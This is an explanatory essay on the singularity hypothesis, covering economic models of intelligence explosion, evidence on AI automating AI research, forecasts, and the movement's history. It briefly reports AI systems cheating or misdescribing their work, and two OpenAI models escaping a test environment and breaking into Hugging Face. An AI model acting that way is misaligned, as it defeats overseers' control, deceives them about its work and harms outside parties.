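Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a much slower timetable than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Allowing for defeaters makes the argument harder to refute but less informative, since someone who expects governments to ban the work can accept the whole argument and still expect no AI++.

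Chalmers gave two main reasons for the first premise. The brain is a kind of machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings in software. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Neither reason shows when this will happen, but the premise allows centuries for it.

The second premise requires what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can keep improving. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to make their next child twice as clever. Training a neural network is more promising, because developers can add data, computing power and better algorithms.

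The explosion comes from the third premise, which rests on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers answered the objection that returns might diminish by arguing that small differences in ability can make enormous differences to what people design, and he compared Alan Turing with an average person. But Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing had yet to be discovered. His example doesn't show that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers could achieve the next 10 per cent gain as easily as they achieved the last.

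### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to what advocates assume about growth after that. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume faster than exponential growth. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and reaches infinity at month 18. Thorstad thinks claims like this are initially so implausible that they need very strong evidence.

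He then gives reasons to expect the opposite. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Even Moore's law fits the pattern. Chip makers kept it going from 1971 to 2014 by spending vastly more on research as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

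These cases show that ideas get harder to find, but not that they do so faster than research effort can grow. Chip makers supplied the extra effort for more than forty years, and advocates reply that AI could supply far more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems do all AI research, efficiency gains at the present pace would multiply the artificial workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

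The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu go further and call forecasts of explosive growth "hard to avoid", even after allowing for falling research productivity. *The limits to explosive growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this result requires "a few mammoth assumptions". One is that new knowledge fully offsets the shrinking benefit of adding more workers and machines.

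Thorstad also disputes how far improvements in hardware have raised machine intelligence. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Bostrom supposed that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling about every 18 months, in line with progress in hardware and software. Thorstad finds this incredible. Even a doubling every two years would make machines 33 million times more intelligent after fifty years, and he asks what such an increase could mean.

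Whether more computation brings diminishing returns in intelligence depends on the unit of measurement. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each doubling of training computation has added roughly four and a half points to it. Someone who treats points as the measure of intelligence will see steeply diminishing returns, since the same gain requires ever more computation, while someone who thinks each point multiplies what a system can do will see the opposite. Economists avoid this problem by asking how much research a system can do, which they can at least try to measure.

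### The condition for an explosion

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues use an equation common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A¹⁻ᵝ Eᵏ

Here k, which economists usually write as lambda, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, as in Solomonoff's model; if k is lower, the gain is smaller. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

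While people do the research, A can improve without E changing. Once AI systems do all of it, better software also increases research effort, because the same computers can run more or better artificial researchers. Suppose E rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵏ through the extra effort and divides it by 2ᵝ because the remaining problems are harder. Progress speeds up only if k is larger than β, meaning the extra effort outweighs the added difficulty. Economists call the ratio k/β the return to research effort, or r, so r must be above 1. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts roughly to the claim that r is at least 1.

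Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three branches of AI research. The study's central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the branches, k averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01. Better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months, so Chan and colleagues start from that rate. The table's top row follows their calculation, and the other rows apply the same equation with smaller values of k.

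| Return to research (r) | First doubling | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39, the average of the central estimates | 4.5 months | 16 days | About 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | About 3 years 5 months |
| 0.73, near the bottom of the range for one branch | 4.5 months | About 21 months | About 8 years |

After nine doublings in the top row, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the model, its speed becomes infinite less than two months later, but Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down in the limit.

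The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90 per cent ranges for the three branches run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress fades. The figures come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. The average k of 1.40 is a reason to suspect this, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. If k were capped at 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold, though a fresh estimate with that cap would probably change β as well. Most estimates also err in the other direction, because they leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

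The assumption that AI systems do all the research matters just as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. A company can run more artificial researchers on the same chips, and AI can take over tasks that only people could do before. If research requires all of its tasks to be done, running more copies of a system can't make up for a task that none of them can do.

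Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation keeps advancing fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it isn't evidence that this will happen.

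### Nordhaus looks for it in the economy

If an economic singularity were approaching, ordinary statistics ought to show it. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus, examines whether they do.

His central question was how easily information technology can replace everything else. Computing is quickly getting cheaper relative to haircuts and housing. A sector whose productivity grows by 30 per cent a year adds one and a half percentage points to overall growth if it makes up 5 per cent of the economy, and fifteen if it makes up half. So growth accelerates only if the fast sector takes a rising share of spending as its prices fall. If people instead buy the computing they need and spend the savings on haircuts and housing, the slow sectors come to make up most of the economy and hold growth down.

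Nordhaus tested this in several ways, mostly with American data. He checked, among other things, whether capital was taking a rising share of national income, whether computers and software were a rising share of that capital, and whether productivity growth was accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, and so had information technology's share of capital, which fits an approaching singularity. But he concluded that a singularity was not near, because productivity growth had not accelerated and the favourable trends were so slow that it would still be many decades off.

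His data came from before today's AI systems, but the economy as a whole still shows little effect from them. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is good evidence that an economic singularity hasn't begun. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because an explosion could start inside a few AI companies and reach the rest of the economy late or only in part.

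### Would computing power get in the way?

An AI workforce could grow quickly while the number of chips stayed the same. AI research experiments need chips, so a huge workforce might spend most of its time waiting for chips to become available. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how far extra thinking can replace extra computing.

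Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing got much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards computing. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they shifted. If it is above 1, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible. If it is below 1, the lack of chips eventually limits progress however many researchers there are, unless ideas are so productive that human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

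Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two different measures. Using raw computing power, they found an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that computing power and researchers were good substitutes. They then counted the experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. By this measure, a company with ten times the computing power and models ten times as large can run no more experiments than before. The elasticity fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

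Neither answer is secure, because the authors had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took only about 10 per cent of its research and development computing that year, with experiments taking the other 90. The error would affect the result only if the true ratio changed over the years, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

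Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that bottlenecks will slow progress but expects workarounds, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms also make the next frontier model more advanced, so a test near the frontier still needs as much compute as before.

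A more promising way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers could predict how a large model would behave from tests a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand experiments in place of one. One such gain wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion, but AI that kept improving these predictions would keep easing the bottleneck. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, but the method can mislead them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high computing power and fairly small ones at low, so a cautious laboratory running small tests might have passed it over.

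### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see this as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others, like Crowcroft, see ordinary tools. These are the main figures that the companies have released:

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
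| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes under high-level human supervision | 1 per cent in March 2026, 26 per cent in August | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | More code need not mean more progress |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs internal coding agents | A hundredfold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI did not give the starting share |
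| How often Claude's decisions in AI research beat those of human researchers | 50 per cent for 2025 models, 64 per cent in April 2026 | Anthropic's own comparison |

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI took over 26 per cent of the working time in a project and did its part instantly, while the rest took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. At 50 per cent it would finish twice as fast, and at 90 per cent ten times. The large gains come as AI's share approaches 100 per cent, when the remaining tasks are the ones that are hardest for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate recursive self-improvement, because the gains from one cycle also have to increase the capacity for the next.

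AI's performance is also uneven. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that took experts a few seconds in 2023. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or describe their work inaccurately.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

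Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out from such evidence whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. By this they mean that progress would speed up with no increase in human researchers, training computation or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three numbers together, and the product has to be more than 1:

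- The return to research, which they put at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5, using Epoch's index.
- The increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured directly.

Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

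The estimate of the real figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies of engineers had not clearly shown that AI made them faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff said in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

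The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people rating themselves, and technical workers in a wider survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the 9 per cent is an average, and the authors believe the gain from each point has been rising, so the latest points may be worth more.

The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper cites another estimate, covering more of the development process, of ten times. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which 9 per cent would exceed. But research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, given the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's use of coding agents, and that would raise the threshold. The result is best read as a rough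 calculation that puts the loop somewhat below the critical strength, with an error large enough to reverse the answer.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that one free, total cost would fall by just half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results cheaply, as when it makes code faster, and least where checking requires a long and expensive test. They therefore think progress in narrow skills such as programming and mathematics is more likely to accelerate in the near term than progress across the whole range of useful work. They also list obstacles outside the laboratory. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, an everyday example of what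 Chalmers called a defeater.

Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. The same few researchers also appear repeatedly in this literature. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the Cunningham paper, and Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote the Forethought report, are among the 22 people who wrote the Chan paper.

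The larger paper bases its own case on the size of the possible AI workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would be enough for about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, an estimate the paper treats as accurate to within a factor of ten. Leading AI companies, by comparison, employ thousands of researchers. The comparison holds only if systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's, and it doesn't account for the computing power that 20 million researchers would need for their experiments.

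The paper also says that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Some of its 22 authors work for companies trying to do this, so they have better information than outsiders but also an interest in the subject seeming important. But most work elsewhere, and the paper asks governments to demand more disclosure from those companies and develop ways to constrain them.

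### Sceptics who accept the progress

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, acknowledges that AI has made astonishing progress, including in his own field. But he argues that present systems optimise objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, while the great advances in science came from new concepts. He asks what objective a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or evolution. He also compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but after seventy years they still can't get those components to sustain one another.

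Klainerman is right that improving components is different from creating a process that keeps itself going. The comparison with chemistry is less convincing, because AI research is already a working process, and companies are replacing the human parts one at a time rather than building the loop from nothing. His point about concepts is harder to answer, because if the next large advance needs an idea as new as the transformer was, progress could still depend on a person having that idea, even if AI excels at everything else.

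Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, stresses the time that experiments take. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Greater intelligence helped an agent choose what to test but didn't shorten the tests. Even an agent that always made the best choice needed about 900 units of time when tests were slow, compared with about 9 when they were a hundred times faster. Luuk built the fixed test time into the simulation, so it can't show that a clever machine would fail to invent quicker tests. But some processes, such as clinical trials, are hard to speed up. He accepts that the obstacle is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. His argument therefore applies better to what superintelligent machines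 could do in medicine or manufacturing than to whether companies can build them.

### The forecasts

In a small forecasting study published in August 2025, METR asked AI experts and people with unusually good forecasting records how likely it was that the pace of growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The experts' median answer was 20 per cent, and the forecasters' was 8 per cent. Both groups answered before any of the 2026 figures came out.

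In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a probability of 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, a view he called reluctant. This does not directly conflict with the view of METR's forecasters, because Clark's forecast is about who does the research and METR's question was about its speed. AI could take over all the research without tripling the pace if chips or slow experiments held it back.

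In November 2026 some forecasters moved their dates earlier. The bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists an update that month from the AI Futures Project, whose title says the intelligence explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 After All". The group is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, and "after all" implies that the group had expected a later date for a time. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published by the news site Defense One on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. "As soon as" gives only the early end of a range, so the experts' best guesses could be much later.

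Other statements that month were warnings more than forecasts. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the head of AI at Meta had declared "Superintelligence is arriving", and that Hinton had said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Hinton's year is a deadline for Congress, and superintelligence could come well after it. In the same article, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming". She said the danger lay in the people who control the technology.

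When forecasters change their minds because of new evidence, the change is informative mainly because of that evidence. Forecasters also read one another, so when several move their dates in the same direction within a month, they may be reacting to a single piece of news. The dates have moved both earlier and later within two years, which is a reason to treat any one of them as provisional.

### Telling a fast trend from an explosion

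AI could keep improving very quickly for years without an intelligence explosion. The clearest difference would be in how long each doubling takes. Under the central estimates above, successive doublings of software efficiency would take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, a total of twelve and a half months. On a steady exponential trend, four doublings at 4.5 months each would take eighteen months. Careful measurement could therefore distinguish the two within about a year of full automation.

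Researchers would also have to subtract the effect of extra chips, since the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. To do this, they would need to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and how fast each part is growing. Companies mostly keep these figures private. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

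Delays can hide an intelligence explosion for a time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the self-improvement loop with three quantities: how much a better system raises research productivity, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. Major training runs can last three months or more, so a loop strong enough to accelerate could still look like an ordinary trend for several of those cycles.

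A spurt would look like an explosion at first, but it would fade once AI had used up the improvements that are easy to check. In an explosion, the gains would spread to the parts of research that had resisted automation. A broader acceleration would also show up outside AI companies, in fields where nobody can check an answer in seconds.

If AI systems came to do nearly all AI research and software efficiency still took four and a half months or longer to double, that would probably mean that the return to research was no higher than 1 or that computing power was limiting progress. In either case, the loop that Good described would exist but would not be explosive.

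## How did the idea move from futurist writing into AI companies?

The idea of the singularity reached AI companies through a small group of enthusiasts, donors and readers, many of whom knew one another. The group formed on a mailing list in the 1990s, and DeepMind, now part of Google, later found its first funding partly through one of the group's conferences. Executives at the leading AI companies now say the singularity is near or has begun, though they mean different things by it.

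### The Extropians and a new word

In 1988 the philosopher Max More first published *Extropy*, a journal for people who hoped technology would let humans live far longer and become far more capable. The name is a play on entropy, and according to *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, More defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy and vitality, among other things. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the Extropy Institute, which More co-founded, to 1990, its email list to 1991 and its first conferences to 1992. Members included Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil.

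Mark Plus, another Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity. Extropians disagreed about what a singularity would involve. Hal Finney (1998), who took the idea seriously, told the list that superhuman minds might be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, but that people could still predict some of their behaviour, just as ants can predict some human behaviour. This is a good objection to the strong form of Vinge's prediction horizon.

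Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 17 in November 1996, wanted to present the idea without the group. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996), a correspondent with the pen name Twirlip of Greymist quoted him as writing that "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". Yudkowsky later asked Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian", and Plus agreed, according to Yudkowsky's account on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

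Yudkowsky (2000) then changed what "Singularitarian" meant. *The Singularitarian Principles* defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and who works to that end. He gave rough percentages for the commitment, with 25 per cent for helping when a chance came up, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for planning and creating them. Singularitarians also had to be willing to share the fate of everyone else, so a person who hoped to become superhuman and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote of the future he had sketched, "I intend to spend my life making it real."

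Not everyone adopted Yudkowsky's definition. Kurzweil used the word for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. In December 2001, More (2001) listed it among the obvious terms still missing from his dictionary of Extropian language. But Yudkowsky's definition had larger consequences, because it made the singularity something to work toward as well as predict. People who set out to build superhuman machines may help bring about what they predict.

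The early movement also mixed meanings of the singularity that Yudkowsky would later separate. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* defined it as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast, and argued for it from the shrinking gaps between language, the printing press, the computer and the internet. Kurzweil's chart uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness. The FAQ then explained the speed-up by a feedback loop in AI, which is Good's idea and doesn't depend on the list of inventions.

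### From hastening it to making it safe

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. He had been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical, but within eight months he was worried that a highly intelligent mind would not automatically be benevolent.

He was partway through this change when he revised the Principles in April 2001. He still thought the link between intelligence and ethics was "probably true", but he no longer knew whether a superintelligence's ethics would include anything people would recognise as kindness or love. He reasoned that every superintelligence would end up serving some goal, and that if humans didn't matter to that goal, as they might not, it could break them up for spare atoms. He turned to what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building a machine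 whose goals would include the good of people.

Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument about goals, not new evidence about dates, so he and his colleagues could still expect an intelligence explosion while coming to fear it. The word "singularity" suited them less and less. Yudkowsky later told readers of his website to "forget the word", because it had picked up unsavoury connotations and the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law.

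From 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which brought futurists together with computer scientists and investors. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with NASA's support. It runs courses for executives, entrepreneurs and graduate students on how fast-improving technologies might solve the world's largest problems, and is not a conventional university. The school recruited its students openly, so NASA's involvement shows that the agency was willing to host the idea in public and gives no sign that it was hiding a forecast.

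At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Summit and its own name to Singularity University, and it soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By then, the people most worried about superhuman AI had largely left the word "singularity" to people who taught business leaders about technology. A few still call themselves "singularitarians". Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* uses the term for a set of views about the possible arrival of AGI, and its author has it on his business card.

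### Donors, readers and founders

DeepMind is the clearest case of the movement's influence. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, the investor Peter Thiel funded Yudkowsky's annual conference, and Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind. Hassabis founded the company in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. Google had already hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012.

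OpenAI's founders came to the subject partly through reading. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Fisher and Severini list Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Thiel among the people who endorsed it. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI the following year, and some of its staff left to start Anthropic in 2021. The endorsements don't prove that the book led to OpenAI, but Altman later described a more direct link. He wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky had spent years warning about what such companies might build, but as a co-founder Altman was in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

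These connections explain who entered the field early and what vocabulary they brought, but they explain much less about why the technology worked. The neural networks that all these companies use came mostly from academic researchers who had no part in the movement, and large technology firms would probably have developed them anyway.

By August 2026 some companies were organising themselves around Good's feedback loop. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to launch Discovery Loop, which planned to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Moves like these are better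 evidence of what people in the industry believe than podcast interviews are, because they require people to leave jobs or invest money. But investors also back ideas with a small chance of an enormous return, so the money doesn't show that they think success is likely.

### What the executives mean

The executives rarely define "singularity", which in Yudkowsky's terms could mean accelerating change, a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion. The last column of this table is therefore an interpretation.

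| Speaker | Statement | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon" (June 2025) | Accelerating change |
| Elon Musk, xAI | The singularity has begun (from January 2026) | Intelligence explosion |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | People stand in its "foothills" (May 2026) | Unclear, but the steep part is still ahead |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Prefers "the AI exponential" | Accelerating change |

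Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* sounds like Vinge but makes many predictions. Altman expected systems that produce new insights to arrive in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. These predictions are incompatible with a strict prediction horizon. He described progress as "one smooth curve", which is much closer to Kurzweil's view.

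Altman also brought in Good's loop. If AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. Fortune (2025) inferred from the essay's title that he expects a slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay's reassuring tone and argued that, by default, things will not be fine.

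Altman's smooth curve also undermines his claim that people have passed a special point. He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If AI's ability doubled every year, then in any year it would be about 1,000 times greater than ten years earlier and about 1,000 times smaller than ten years later. This is true at every point on the curve, so a steep climb ahead can't show that anyone has crossed a threshold. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, made this objection in Live Science and added that people could identify the singularity only in hindsight.

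Altman's forecast about new insights in 2026 has done better. Klainerman, who is sceptical of the whole idea, accepts that many of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 are correct. But proving theorems isn't the same as designing a better AI system, so Altman could still be wrong about the takeoff.

Altman said in July 2026 that we are "in the singularity", just after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, about the incident. Jackson said that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.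 His conditions fit a machine takeover better than any of the three usual meanings of "singularity". Crowcroft, the Cambridge professor, attributed the escape to a badly built test environment.

Musk has made similar claims for years. In February 2025 he said humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and from January 2026 he argued that it had already begun. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) reports that he told an audience at Davos that same month that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by the end of 2027. Vinge's singularity starts with an AI smarter than any human, so both of Musk's claims can be true only if he counts the period leading up to such an AI as part of the singularity.

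In a later post, Musk wrote that "AI is already superhuman at many things" and that we are in the singularity. He seems to mean superhuman ability, so his usage is closest to the intelligence explosion. But Good's argument requires a machine that is superhuman at designing machines, not just at some other task, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic.

The Week reported that Hassabis made his "foothills" remark at a company conference. Marcus called "foothills" the safer choice of word. Amodei avoids the term "singularity", but his company, Anthropic, has claimed that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, which is a claim about an intelligence explosion.

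### Researchers who disagree

In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh defines the singularity as a point where AI transforms civilisation in ways that people can't control or predict, most likely because AI systems are rapidly designing their successors. His definition combines a prediction horizon with an intelligence explosion as its cause. He doesn't think the singularity has happened.

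Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, also reject Altman's claim. The University of Sydney (2026), where they work, summarized their objection: AI can't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. Whether AI can do these things is a test for an intelligence explosion, but saying flatly that it can't goes a little too far. Klainerman describes two systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the results, and AlphaEvolve, which has proposed changes to algorithms used to train its own language model. Both improve parts of the technology behind them within limits that people set, so the stronger objection is that people still run the process.

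Marcus measured today's systems against ten tasks he had drawn up with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing an Oscar-standard screenplay and making a Nobel-standard discovery. By his count, AI can do at most two. The list is a reasonable test for AGI that matches the best human experts, but it is less useful for detecting an intelligence explosion, which could begin with machines that excel at AI research even if they write screenplays badly.

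Crowcroft accused Musk and the AI companies of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". They do profit when people believe a transformation is close, which is a good reason to check their claims against outside evidence. But this doesn't show that the claims are wrong, since a company can also profit from a true claim.

### Is it a religion?

Critics have long called the singularity a religious idea expressed in technical terms. "The rapture for nerds", a phrase from the novelist Ken MacLeod, compares it with the moment when, in some Christian prophecies, God lifts the faithful into heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that Kurzweil, Moravec and others repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Believers feel out of place in the present world and expect a perfect one to replace it, where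 they will live in new and better bodies. In the modern version, those bodies are machines or computer simulations.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk, which imagines an otherwise benign superintelligence that punishes people who failed to help bring it into existence. In a 2018 article, she compared it with Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In both cases, an enormous reward or punishment is supposed to outweigh a small probability. The basilisk is an extreme case, and people can accept a forecast of superintelligence without accepting the basilisk.

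Some of the movement's own writing supports the comparison. Kurzweil has called the singularity our "destiny", and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Thiel has used the language of prophecy against Yudkowsky, his former ally. Gizmodo quotes recordings of a September 2025 talk in which Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

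Yudkowsky recognized early that people might see the singularity as a religious idea. His Principles require a Singularitarian to treat it as a natural event that people cause with technology. They allow anyone to identify it with a religious apocalypse "as long as you keep quiet about it". He also wrote that something fated to happen whatever people do is destiny, not a natural event, so Kurzweil's "destiny" would count as mystical by that rule.

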